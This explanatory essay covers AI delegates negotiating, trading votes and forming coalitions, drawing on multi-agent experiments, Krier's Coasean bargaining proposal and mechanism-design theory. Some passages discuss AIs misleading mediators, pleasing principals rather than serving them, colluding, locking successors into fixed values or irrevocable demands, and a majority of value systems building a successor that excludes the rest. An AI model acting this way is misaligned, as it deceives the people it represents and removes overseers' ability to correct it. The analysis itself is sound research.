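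*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) did let a majority form, but its voters were simulated and followed a formula. Each voter began with a favourite sentence about how to deal with global warming. An AI mediator picked two groups of voters at a time, and GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences of up to 15 words that combined their positions. The mediator then proposed the sentence closest in meaning to the average of the two positions, giving the larger group more weight. In the simplest version, voters accepted the new sentence if it was closer to their favourite than the status quo was. The process stopped when one group contained a majority.

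In experiments by Briman and colleagues, finding a text that a majority would accept took 4.8 steps on average. It took 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote only one sentence at a time, and 41.8 when it wrote sentences at random. Language models can therefore speed up this search. The results were similar with a newer model, GPT-4o mini.

Another version added coalition discipline, which let members leave their group for a new one only if enough of the group approved. Discipline kept the final text closer to what the members of the winning group wanted. But when voters also followed the simplest rule strictly, some runs had still not produced a majority after 10,000 steps. Discipline holds small groups together, which can make it harder for them to merge into a large one.

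The voters in this model had no reason to trade votes, because they were all choosing a single sentence. The mediator also knew everyone's favourite, and the voters never lied about it. Briman and colleagues leave strategic voters for later work. Real delegates might exaggerate their principals' positions to pull the average towards those positions.

### Exchange among many agents

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a market in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed employees about which of their belongings they might sell and what they might buy. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the employees' behalf. Sixty-nine employees participated, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026), and each had $100 in gift cards to spend. Their agents made 186 deals, so the average employee took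 part in more than five. The employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

Anthropic was struck by how well this worked. The result is good evidence that agents can find joint gains for real people after only an interview, although the participants worked for the company that made the model. But every deal needed only a buyer and a seller, and selling a snowboard does almost no harm to anyone else. No agent had to assemble a majority or account for the risk that one would form against its principal.

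The employees' agents also had money, which matters a lot. Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents would still need money. Each agent started with one good and needed a different one, could take one action per round, and succeeded if it had the good it needed at the end. Barter alone worked for very small groups, but the success rate fell below 50 per cent by the time there were 8 to 12 agents.

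Direct swaps become rare in larger groups. In a group of twelve with random needs, the agent that has what you need also needs what you have only one time in eleven. Everyone else has to arrange a chain of exchanges, taking goods they don't need so they can trade them later.

Adding a central planner or letting agents give each other IOUs helped only slightly. The agents could explain why a common currency would be useful, but they never started using the IOUs as one. When Imas and Krishnan gave them money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, every agent got what it needed.

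The planner's poor results are surprising. The exchange satisfied everyone, so a solution existed, and a simple program that knew who had and needed each good could have found it. The failure probably comes from how the models used the planner rather than from the difficulty of the problem. Imas and Krishnan describe the models only as state of the art, and newer ones might do better.

Delegates trading votes would have the same difficulty finding partners. Money is a less reliable solution for them, because votes may have no ordinary market price. A comprehensive package could make all the exchanges at once, so nobody would have to find a chain of partners. But someone would have to write the package and get it passed, and the best evidence that agents can do this comes from groups of five.

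### Whether the agents stay together

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) came closest to measuring whether groups of agents stay together. Its agents made rules for difficult cases involving AI, such as a collision caused by a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned 5. Some groups had ten different open models, and others had five copies of a single model.

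| | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes returned to an earlier supporter | 16% | 45% |
| Moves into or out of the winning side between rounds | 39% | 36% |
| Rounds spent on the winning side after first joining it | 55% | 53% |

The first row shows that copies of the same model returned favours much more often than agents in mixed groups, but part of the difference comes from group size. A random vote would go to any particular agent 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. The mixed groups returned favours only slightly more often than chance, while the copies did so about twice as often as chance. The other two rows show almost no difference between the groups, and individual agents varied far more than the groups did.

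In both kinds of group, the winning side changed a lot from one round to the next. This is weak evidence about coalitions of delegates. The agents had no principals and no stake in the rules, so they had nothing to trade and no reason to stay with a partner. An agent that changed sides wasn't necessarily breaking a promise or accepting a better offer. The models were also fairly small, and one, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

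Sarker and colleagues had the same agents meet twenty times, but an agent couldn't promise its vote on the next project in return for a vote on the current one, so the agents had no continuing deal to keep or break. Some models would find it hard even to reach a new agreement every time. The farm deal in Congress survived about ten renewals. If each game were independent of the last, Grok agents, which agreed 68.5 per cent of the time, would agree ten times in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek agents, which agreed 94.5 per cent of the time, would do so 57 per cent of the time.

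None of these experiments lets an outsider make a better offer to the members of a coalition that already has a majority. In the five-agent games, the saboteur could only obstruct. If it had interests of its own and was free to bargain, it could offer its vote to three of the others in return for a package that left out the fourth, and those four votes would be enough to pass the package.

The hard bargainers would be the obvious agents for an outsider to approach. In the games with two of them, the best package that all four honest agents could accept was worth about 17 points out of 100 less to a hard bargainer than its ideal, while the other two honest agents gave up almost nothing. An outsider that offered a hard bargainer some of those points back might well win it over, even if the original four had worked together without trouble for nineteen games.

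## A proposal for personal agents that bargain over everything

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity for the Cosmos Institute, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes giving everyone an AI agent that bargains for them over matters ranging from diesel fumes to local planning. He expects this bargaining to replace a lot of regulation. He imagines millions of agents, while few experiments with negotiating AI agents have involved more than a dozen.

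### The Coase theorem

The proposal is named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining takes no time, money or effort and legal rights are clearly defined, people will agree on the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights at first.

Suppose a factory would gain 100 by running at night, and the noise would cost its neighbour 60. If she has a right to quiet, the factory can pay her between 60 and 100 to accept the noise. If the factory has a right to make noise, she would pay at most 60 to stop it, which isn't enough. The factory runs at night either way. If the noise cost her 140 instead, the factory would close at night either way. The starting right therefore affects who pays, but not whether the factory runs at night.

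Coase knew that finding partners, negotiating and enforcing a deal are expensive in practice. These transaction costs resemble Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs. When a factory has thousands of neighbours, the costs usually exceed any possible gain from a deal, so governments regulate instead.

Krier accepts that starting rights also matter more in practice than in the theorem. A poor farmer who needs cash may accept a low price for letting a factory pollute, and people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier therefore treats the choice of starting rights as a constitutional question, and would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

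### A personal advocate for everyone

In Krier's proposal, each person has an AI delegate, called a personal advocate, that learns what they want through conversation and keeps updating as they change. It might learn that someone tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery truck's agent planning a route would face a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and could either pay the residents or send the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents could drop the price to zero.

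Bargaining is harder when a deal needs many people's consent. A developer who wants to build in a residential area would have to satisfy every homeowner, and any of them could hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. He argues that owners then do best by answering honestly, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their payment.

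If every owner has to agree, a common price must satisfy the most reluctant owner, so she can gain by exaggerating the amount she needs. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. If all three are honest, each gets 30. If the third owner claims 45 instead, each gets 45, and the developer still accepts. She risks losing the deal, since she doesn't know the developer's limit. A price that didn't depend on the owners' answers would remove the temptation to exaggerate, but it would also miss some good deals.

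Krier adds two safeguards against holdouts. Owners who claim a very high value would pay a regular tax on that value, and a group that blocked a project would have to compensate people who lost out as a result, such as tenants facing higher rents.

Krier would let willingness to pay decide commercial matters but give everyone equal voting weight on community values, regardless of wealth. He gives neighbourhood character as an example of a question for equal votes, yet the developer in his example settles that question with money. Deciding which matters to settle each way would be a major political fight. Krier doesn't say how large a majority an equal-vote decision would need.

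Agents could also quickly form temporary alliances, which Krier calls "flash coalitions". If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could join together and demand a joint price. Krier hopes these coalitions would help poor neighbourhoods stand up to big companies. The state would act as a "framework guarantor", enforcing contracts and protecting basic rights. It would also forbid things that no payment could make acceptable, such as creating a pandemic.

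### Delegates, mediators and arbitrators

Forethought, a research organisation, published more detailed designs as part of the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026). In these designs, AI delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, which hears confidential information from each side and looks for a deal that every side would like. During the negotiation, a delegate asks its principal a question only when the matter is important and the delegate isn't sure of the answer. It then brings the principal a proposal and explains why it would be difficult to get more.

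Many deals never happen because a later disagreement could be too expensive to resolve. In another sketch, Forethought suggests a standard contract clause that sends disputes to an AI arbitrator, which would gather the evidence, explain its decision and release any money held in escrow. The losing side could pay a small fee for another automated review or a larger one for a human reviewer, and could ultimately go to court.

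Forethought is more cautious than Krier about how soon this could work. Its researchers judged that existing systems weren't secure enough for high-stakes negotiations and that nobody could yet verify an arbitrator's neutrality. They also thought nobody had worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests rather than just please the principal. They suggest starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office. They warn that better coordination could also help companies collude or a small group plan a coup.

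Cheaper bargaining can create new costs too. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cause congestion in markets and make prices harder to see.

### Paying with concessions

In the three-region example, money would make vote trading unnecessary. Suppose everyone affected by a public works project has to consent to it. A, which gains 5 from its own project, can pay B and C the 2 that each loses and still keep 1. B and C can do the same with their projects at any time. All three projects go ahead, each region ends up with 1, and nobody has to join a coalition.

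If the regions decide by equal votes and may not pay each other, A can offer only its support on other issues. Krier doesn't describe such trades, but he expects agents to find compromises with millions of others, and without payments, many of those compromises would have to be package deals. The comprehensive package gives each region 1, as the payments did. But if a majority is enough, A and B can leave C out. Package deals, and the risk of exclusion they bring, would therefore matter most in the part of Krier's system meant to protect people without money.

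Governments often face a similar restriction, because paying another country for a concession can be politically awkward. Negotiators instead use issue linkage, settling two or more issues in a single deal. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known proposals for linkage were attempts to use power in one area to win concessions in another. For example, Richard Nixon's administration got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Tollison and Willett argued that linkage could also work as an ordinary exchange that leaves both countries better off.

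Adding issues doesn't always help. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that it can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every side prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or eliminate this zone. The made-up numbers below show both effects.

| Issue | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing rights | 6 | −2 |
| Lower tariffs | −3 | 5 |
| A border change | 1 | −4 |

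Country 2 would reject a deal on fishing alone, and country 1 would reject one on tariffs alone. If they link the two issues, each gains 3. If country 1 then insists on including the border change, country 2 ends up with −1 and rejects the whole package. If payments are possible, country 1 could rescue the deal by paying country 2 more than 1.

Linkage can also weaken existing cooperation. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) considers tying an environmental agreement to an economic one. This may bring more countries into the environmental agreement, where each is tempted to let others do the work, but it may also leave fewer countries in the economic agreement.

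AI delegates could test thousands of combinations of issues and leave out an issue that would ruin a deal. To do so, they would need to know how much each side cared about every issue, and each side might have a reason to lie about this.

### Why private information prevents good deals

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that free bargaining isn't enough to produce every good deal. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only what an object is worth to themselves, and either might value it more. Without an outside subsidy, no set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more while also giving both of them a reason to take part and be honest.

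*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) shows why with an example of a seller and a buyer. The object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8 to the seller, and equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the buyer. They should trade unless it is worth 8 to the seller and 2 to the buyer.

A seller who values the object at 8 would then sell it half the time. To break even, she has to receive an average of at least 4 over all cases, including those with no sale. A seller who values it at 0 could get the same 4 by pretending to value it at 8, so she will be honest only if honesty gains her at least 4. By the same reasoning, a buyer who values the object at 10 has to gain at least 4.

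Each of these types appears half the time, so to keep both the buyer and the seller honest, the rules would need to give them a combined average gain of at least 4. But trade creates a gain of 10 a quarter of the time and 2 half the time, an average of only 3.5.

The rules therefore have to let some good deals fail. If the price is always halfway between the two values, honesty is each side's best strategy only if the rules block three eighths of the trades in which one side is eager and the other reluctant. Better prices can reduce this share to one sixth, but not to zero.

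Faster agents wouldn't prevent this loss, which would occur even if bargaining took no time. Forethought acknowledges that people will sometimes gain by misleading its mediator, and hopes to make such opportunities rare or hard to spot. But a capable delegate working for one principal might be very good at spotting them.

### Rationing claims to care a lot

The same difficulty arises in voting. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people choose between two options. Each person prefers one or the other with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four possibilities are equally likely. When they disagree, the person who cares more should win. But if they were asked how much they cared, both would always say 2. The best fair rule is to hold a vote and flip a coin if they disagree. When one of them cares more, the coin flip gives the wrong result half the time.

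Bargaining over two decisions at once can produce a better result. Suppose Nina and Omar are deciding whether to build a library and whether to build a car park.

| | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | −1 | −2 |

Nina and Omar disagree about both the library and the car park, so separate votes would mean two coin flips. The result might be the car park without the library. Both would prefer the library alone, since Nina would get 2 instead of 1 and Omar would lose 1 instead of 2.

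Jackson and Sonnenschein solve this by making each person call exactly one of the decisions important. If only one person calls a decision important, that person gets their way on it. Nina picks the library, which she wants, and Omar picks the car park, which he opposes, so they build only the library. Nina has no reason to lie, because calling the car park important would stop her from calling the library important. In effect, each person has one strong vote and one weak one, as in a stricter version of storable votes.

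People who care equally about both decisions have to pick one at random, so mistakes still happen. Suppose Nina and Omar disagree on a decision and one of them cares about it more than the other does. If each of them cares more about one of the two decisions, the result is always right. The chance of a mistake is one quarter if exactly one of them cares equally about both, and one half if both do. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations, it is one quarter, half of what it was with separate votes.

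The result improves as people link more decisions. With a large number, a person will care strongly about roughly half of them, so a rule that makes everyone call half of them important forces very few lies. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that a similar method works for almost any kind of decision. With *K* linked decisions, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*K*. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* finds a method that makes the loss shrink exponentially. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a definition in Jackson and Sonnenschein's paper, but the theorem still holds.

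Linking even a few decisions can help a lot. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people divide objects, each worth either 1 or 10 to each person. Flipping a coin for an object creates an average value of 5.50, and always giving it to whoever values it more would create 7.75. The best method of linking gives 7.19 per object with two objects, which is three quarters of the possible improvement over a coin flip, and 7.50 with four.

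In ordinary vote trading, a deal between some voters often harms the others. Under this kind of linking, a person who is as honest as the ration allows can expect close to the ideal result on average, whatever everyone else does. The most that any group can gain by coordinating its claims shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. If AI delegates had to bargain under such rules, their principals would have little reason to form a bloc.

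However, the method works only if people accept all the decisions together. Suppose a seller has ten objects, five worth 8 to her and five worth nothing. If she could withdraw individual objects after seeing the results, she could claim to want the worthless ones and be eager to sell the rest. She would then withdraw the objects she really wanted and sell the worthless ones for an average of about 4.5 each, compared with 3 if she were honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest that this helps explain why real deals are often all or nothing. A linked set of decisions is therefore a kind of package deal, but a rule fixed in advance determines its outcome. Someone still has to choose which decisions to link, and could abuse that power.

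### When preferences are correlated

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem assumes that the decisions are alike and that a person's preference on one gives no clue to their preference on another. Political issues are usually more connected than that. If the connection is perfect, so that each person cares equally about every issue, linking the decisions achieves nothing, because no issue matters more to a person than any other.

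If people who care strongly about one decision instead always care little about the next, linking just two decisions gives the right result every time. Between these extremes, correlation can speed up or slow down the improvement, but linking enough decisions still brings the result close to the ideal.

In the voting example, Nina and Omar disagree about both decisions but still gain from linking them because they have different priorities. Even two parties that disagree about everything could benefit in this way if their priorities differed.

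Linking many issues may help less than expected if they reflect the same few concerns. Suppose forty proposals reflect only four underlying concerns, and each person has the same preference on all ten proposals in a group. Linking all forty would then work no better than linking four, and the 1/√*K* in Jackson and Sonnenschein's bound would be 0.5 instead of 0.16.

With three or more people, some of them could coordinate their claims and distort the result. To prevent this, the rules compare everyone's claims with the pattern that honest, independent people would produce, and replace suspicious claims with random ones. But the claims of honest people in a religious or regional bloc would also be correlated, so this test could flag them as conspirators.

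The rules could account for how much people are expected to agree. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that honesty would then still be nearly the best policy if everyone else was honest, but it would no longer guarantee a good result, and people might settle into other ways of behaving. Jackson and Sonnenschein's strongest conclusions therefore don't cover a public divided into blocs.

Differences between the issues create a further difficulty. A large collection of decisions can be sorted into groups of similar ones, and the theorem applies to each group. But Jackson and Sonnenschein say that little is known about linking a small number of dissimilar problems. A deal that combines a tax cut, a new prison and a change to abortion law would link problems of this kind.

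### Bargaining costs that carry information

The reader comments on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute include several serious objections. One reader points out that some transaction costs are useful because people show how much they want something by accepting them. Job applicants can now use AI to send huge numbers of tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to tell who really wants the job. AI interviewers might help, but this reader sees an arms race that either side could win.

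Something similar could happen in politics. A resident who spends three evenings at planning meetings shows that the plan matters to her. If a delegate can attend every meeting with almost no effort, its attendance is no longer evidence of how much she cares. Jackson and Sonnenschein's rationing could replace part of that evidence, because with a limited supply of claims, using one on an issue leaves fewer for the others, even when sending it takes no effort.

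Another reader worries about enforcement. Someone with a more powerful agent might cheat the payment system and bribe whoever was supposed to stop it, and agents could differ in ability much more than people do. Krier's essay proposes public vouchers or computing credits for those who can't afford a good agent, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because a better negotiator may win at other people's expense, while a better phone doesn't make theirs worse.

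The economist Randall Holcombe defines the political elite as the people who can bargain easily over public policy. He argues that they make the deals that are best for themselves, often at the expense of everyone who finds bargaining too difficult. This advantage would disappear if AI made bargaining equally easy for everyone, but if some people had much better agents, they could form a new elite that lasted as long as the difference in quality did. Its members would only need to agree on keeping that advantage.

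A third reader expects bottlenecks as bargaining increases. A company may not find it worthwhile to negotiate separately with every customer, even if it loses some customers by refusing. This reader suggests large intermediary institutions as one solution, and thinks society needs institutions of every size. Unions, parties and consumer groups that negotiated for their members would probably last much longer than a flash coalition.

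### Promises by those in power

According to the political version of the Coase theorem, if nothing hindered bargaining, people would agree on efficient policies however they shared political power. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that no outside authority can hold a ruler to a promise, whereas a court can make a company pay if it breaks a contract.

Suppose some merchants could invest 20 and get back 60. The government promises to take only 20 in tax, which would leave each side 20 better off. Once the merchants have invested, the government can do better by taking all 60, and no one can stop it. The merchants expect this, so they don't invest. Both sides miss a deal that would have benefited them, even though negotiating it cost nothing.

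*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the argument. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they first had to redistribute political power to use them.

In Krier's equal-vote mode, the majority would be in the government's position. A and B could sign a comprehensive package with C, build their own projects and then vote to cancel C's. A contract wouldn't protect C if the same majority could change the law that enforces it.

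Krier calls this problem tricky and offers two replies. He argues that if agents price everything publicly, a ruler who takes what belongs to others will suffer more political damage. He also wants to automate much of government oversight, including audits, the monitoring of public spending and the search for signs that companies have captured their regulators.

These measures would probably work better against secret corruption than against an open breach of a promise. An audit can reveal a hidden bribe, and voters or courts can then act. But Congress cut food aid in 2025 in public votes, and everyone could see who had voted for the cut. Transparency protects C only if someone has the power and the will to punish A and B. The government might also control the auditing systems, or refuse to give them the data they need. Forethought notes that its more ambitious plans for oversight would probably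 need new laws, and that the institutions under scrutiny might resist them.

The lack of an enforcer also makes the majority less secure. If no outside authority can hold A and B to their promises to C, none can hold them to their promises to each other. They would need some other reason to stay together, or a commitment they couldn't reverse.

### Many coalitions or one

Krier mostly predicts coalitions that form for a single dispute and then dissolve. He compares governance under his system to a thermostat, with rules on noise or parking adjusting as people's wishes change. But he expects agents to settle on stable arrangements for most issues, because constant renegotiation would use a lot of resources even for very capable AI. People could agree to keep some rules fixed, such as basic property rights, and leave others open to renegotiation.

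A rule can be stable without a stable coalition. A limit on night-time noise can last for years because nobody finds it worth changing, even if the people who first agreed to it never work together again.

Where payments are allowed, coalitions will probably be short-lived. The 10,000 residents who sell a factory the right to pollute have no further business with one another once they are paid. They also have little need for a permanent organisation if their agents can form a new coalition instantly.

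Krier's reason for expecting stability is harder to accept where people can trade only votes, because his proposal is supposed to make bargaining extremely easy. Suppose A gets 3 a year from its alliance with B, and C offers a deal worth 5 a year. If A loses 0.1 by switching partners, and the payoffs arrive steadily through the year, A recovers the loss in about 18 days. If AI reduces the loss to 0.001, A recovers it in about four hours. Easier bargaining would therefore make it worthwhile to leave a coalition for a smaller or briefer gain.

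A lasting coalition could still form if people could sell or exchange their future votes under enforceable contracts. Krier wants the state to enforce agents' agreements, but he doesn't say whether those should include promises about votes.

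## A majority bloc that cannot be dissolved: delegates in the parliamentary model

If two blocs committed all their future votes to each other, they would have a majority that no rival could break up by offering either bloc a better trade. Philosophers noticed this possibility in a thought experiment about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, describes a model he was developing with Toby Ord, in which a person unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Suppose she gives egoism a 90 per cent probability and utilitarianism, which tells her to maximise everyone's happiness, 10 per cent. She would live mostly for herself, but the utilitarian delegates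 could give way on most issues to win one they cared about a lot, such as donating part of her income to research on preventing human extinction.

Under ordinary majority rule, 90 egoists out of 100 delegates can win every vote and have no reason to trade. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates act as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes then give an option a 10 per cent chance, which is worth bargaining over. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this proportional chances voting. It keeps a majority from dictating every decision and encourages even a strong majority to look for compromises, since any vote for an option it hates could make that option win.

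The parliament adopts the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery, but the delegates don't know this. The person benefits from their compromises without the risk of following a theory she hardly believes.

### What the lottery does to vote trading

The three regions and their public works projects show why the lottery matters. Suppose they vote on each project separately, and a project with one bloc's votes has a 1/3 chance of passing. If B votes for A's project, its chance of passing rises by 1/3, which is worth 5/3 to A. Voting for B's project lowers A's expected payoff by 2/3. A therefore gains 1 from the trade, and so does B, whatever anyone else has agreed.

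| Pairs that trade | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1 |
| A and B, A and C | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| All three pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under majority rule, A and B have no reason to trade with C once they have each other's votes, but under the lottery each of them still gains by doing so. Once all three pairs have traded, every project is certain to pass, so the blocs reach the comprehensive package without anyone proposing it.

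However, 1.33 is more than 1, so A and B would still do better if both could promise never to trade with C. The promise has to be binding because each of them is tempted to break it. The lottery reduces the reward for shutting C out from 2 to 0.33.

The trick also depends on the delegates not knowing the true voting rule. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually work it out. AI delegates that did so would bargain as they do under majority rule. A real lottery would avoid this, but it would sometimes adopt a policy that almost everyone opposed.

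### Voting the others out for good

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, invited readers to work out the model's missing details together. Bostrom had ruled out blackmail between delegates without fully defining it, and had not said who sets the agenda.

Suppose an AI's values come from several value systems that vote, and the AI is designing a more powerful successor. A majority of the value systems can vote for a successor that represents only them, and the others then lose their influence permanently. According to one participant, two workshops in Boston found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for building successors might prevent it, but only if the rule defined "successor" without loopholes, which is hard to do.

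A reply pointed out that this is almost the same as irreversibly forming a majority voting bloc. The difference is that a lottery picks the successor. Suppose A and B propose a successor that serves only the two of them, and C proposes one that serves only C. On average, A and B each get 1.33 and C gets −1, the same as when A and B trade only with each other. But one draw now settles every later decision, so C gets either 5 every year or −4 every year.

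As a remedy, the same reply suggested that the delegates agree not to vote for any proposal that locks others out. Each has an interest in agreeing to this before they know which proposals will come up and in what order. The writer doubted that all of them would sign, since a delegate might prefer to try to lock its opponents out first.

Another participant wanted the delegates to do all their bargaining before they know what they will have to decide. If there is only one decision, a theory with slightly more delegates can win it even when the decision matters very little under that theory and enormously under its rival, because the rival's delegates have nothing to trade. Delegates that bargained in advance could agree on how to handle such cases.

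### The race to sign

Suppose that A and B, under ordinary majority rule, sign an irrevocable contract to vote for each other's projects every year, and software casts the votes so that neither can renege. C can't win either of them over with a better offer, because their votes are already committed. A and C would still both prefer A's project alone, so the majority cycle remains, but A can no longer act on that preference. The farm deal in Congress lacked this protection because it depended on both sides wanting to continue it.

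All the competition therefore takes place before anyone signs. If A suspects that B and C are talking, it has a reason to sign with one of them immediately, even on poor terms, because it would lose 4 if left out. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the general pattern. Agents that care only about consequences want to commit as early as possible, because other agents of the same kind will give in to a credible threat.

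If each pair is equally likely to sign first, a bloc's expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3, or about 0.67 a year. Like Weingast's legislators, blocs that don't know who will be left out should all prefer the comprehensive package, which gives each of them a certain payoff of 1.

They should also prefer a rule against early binding over a race to bind first. Under the rule, majorities take turns in power, which gives the same average result as the race, but no bloc risks losing 4 every year permanently, and the three can keep negotiating the comprehensive package.

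The race is worth more to a bloc that expects to be inside. If its chance of being inside is *p*, the race is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, the race is worth 2.3. A and B can both be above 71 per cent, but all three blocs can't be, because exactly two end up inside, so the three chances must add up to 200 per cent.

Overconfident delegates could all believe it anyway. If each thought it had an 80 per cent chance, each would expect 1.6 from the race and reject a ban that would have helped it. But accurate delegates might soon work out which two blocs were most likely to become partners, and there would then be very little time in which all three blocs wanted the comprehensive package.

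### Commitments that people can't make

A politician can pledge her vote for life, but others know she can change her mind. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. An AI's developers could retrain it to keep a commitment, then show others that they had done so by using tools that examine its internal workings. An AI could also hand over its decisions to a successor with fixed values.

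In DiGiovanni's model, two AIs each choose a program, a procedure that will set their own demands when they bargain. A program can take the other side's program into account. For example, one AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before either settles on a single program, each can commit to some limits, spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. An AI might deliberately close these channels so that its rival gains nothing by committing first. This is risky because the rival can do the same.

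*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains why commitments are more powerful when they are conditional. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both do it. Promising to cooperate regardless invites betrayal, while promising to cooperate only if the other player does solves the problem. A's delegate could similarly commit to vote for B's project only if B's program votes for A's, without needing a court to enforce the deal.

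Conditional commitments could also protect C. A's delegate could commit to reject every package that leaves out a bloc, provided at least one other delegate makes the same commitment. If two of the three do, no two-bloc package can get a majority. The condition protects A, because if A alone gave up exclusive deals, B and C would have more reason to make one with each other.

DiGiovanni's model doesn't cover this situation because it has only two agents, so no third party can make a better offer. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information.

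### When commitments clash

Committing early is dangerous if others are doing the same. In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, leaving demands that total 120 per cent and that neither side can reduce.

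The damage need not be permanent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies players who can pay to commit themselves to a demand, with each agreement becoming the starting point for the next negotiation. They get nothing in any period when their demands clash. But if they are patient and commitment costs very little, some equilibria come close to the best possible result.

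The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs that failed to agree could honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Delegates trading votes might agree to all vote for the comprehensive package if their demands clash. But making a clash less harmful may tempt them to demand more. The Center considers it an open research question under what conditions agents would choose to join such schemes.

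Requiring unanimity would protect C, but it can also cause wasteful delay. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) shows this for players who can announce a minimum share that they must receive in return for their vote, when each announcement has some chance of becoming binding. An earlier version of the paper reports that every other rule is fully efficient, even one that requires all but one of the votes. This is probably because the others can go ahead without a holdout. An all-but-one rule would still protect nearly everybody if there were a hundred blocs, but with only three it is the same as majority rule.

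Experiments with language models show a similar trade-off. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), GPT-4.1 played the representatives of three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests. Each menu of eight plans included exactly one that helped everyone. Over two versions of each game, majority rule changed the status quo in 15 of 24 cases, always at one group's expense. Unanimity changed it in only two, and both changes helped all three groups.

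Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the representative whose group was at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the representative who controlled the ballot put such a plan to a vote only 6 times. When it could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would produce. Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the threatened representative vetoed all 83 that would have hurt its group but couldn't get a better plan onto the ballot.

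### Promises that depend on the result

Delegates could also hold a majority together without binding any votes, by making promises that depend on the result, the kind Lazrak and Zhang study. Such promises secure an efficient reform if no group with enough votes to defeat it would lose from it overall, after adding what others have promised the group's members and subtracting what those members have promised. No such group can then profit by switching sides.

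Suppose a reform needs three votes out of four and is worth −5, 1, 2 and 10 to the four voters. The opponent and the weakest supporter could defeat it together. Their combined loss if it passes is 4, so the strongest supporter has to promise them 4 in total.

If the reform is worth only 3 to its strongest supporter, defending it takes larger promises. If supporters promise a total of 4, they gain so little from the reform that they are easy to win over. The smallest promises that work total 4.5 and leave the opponent with −0.5 and everyone else with 0.5.

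These results require that voters can coordinate in groups of any size and cannot withdraw a promise without the recipient's consent. Lazrak and Zhang give an example that has no stable outcome without the rule on promises. Three voters decide by majority on a reform worth −3, 2 and 2 to them. Whenever a promise secures more support than the reform needs, its maker gains by withdrawing or reducing it, and the opponent can then make a counteroffer. AI delegates that could make irrevocable promises would avoid this problem more easily than people do.

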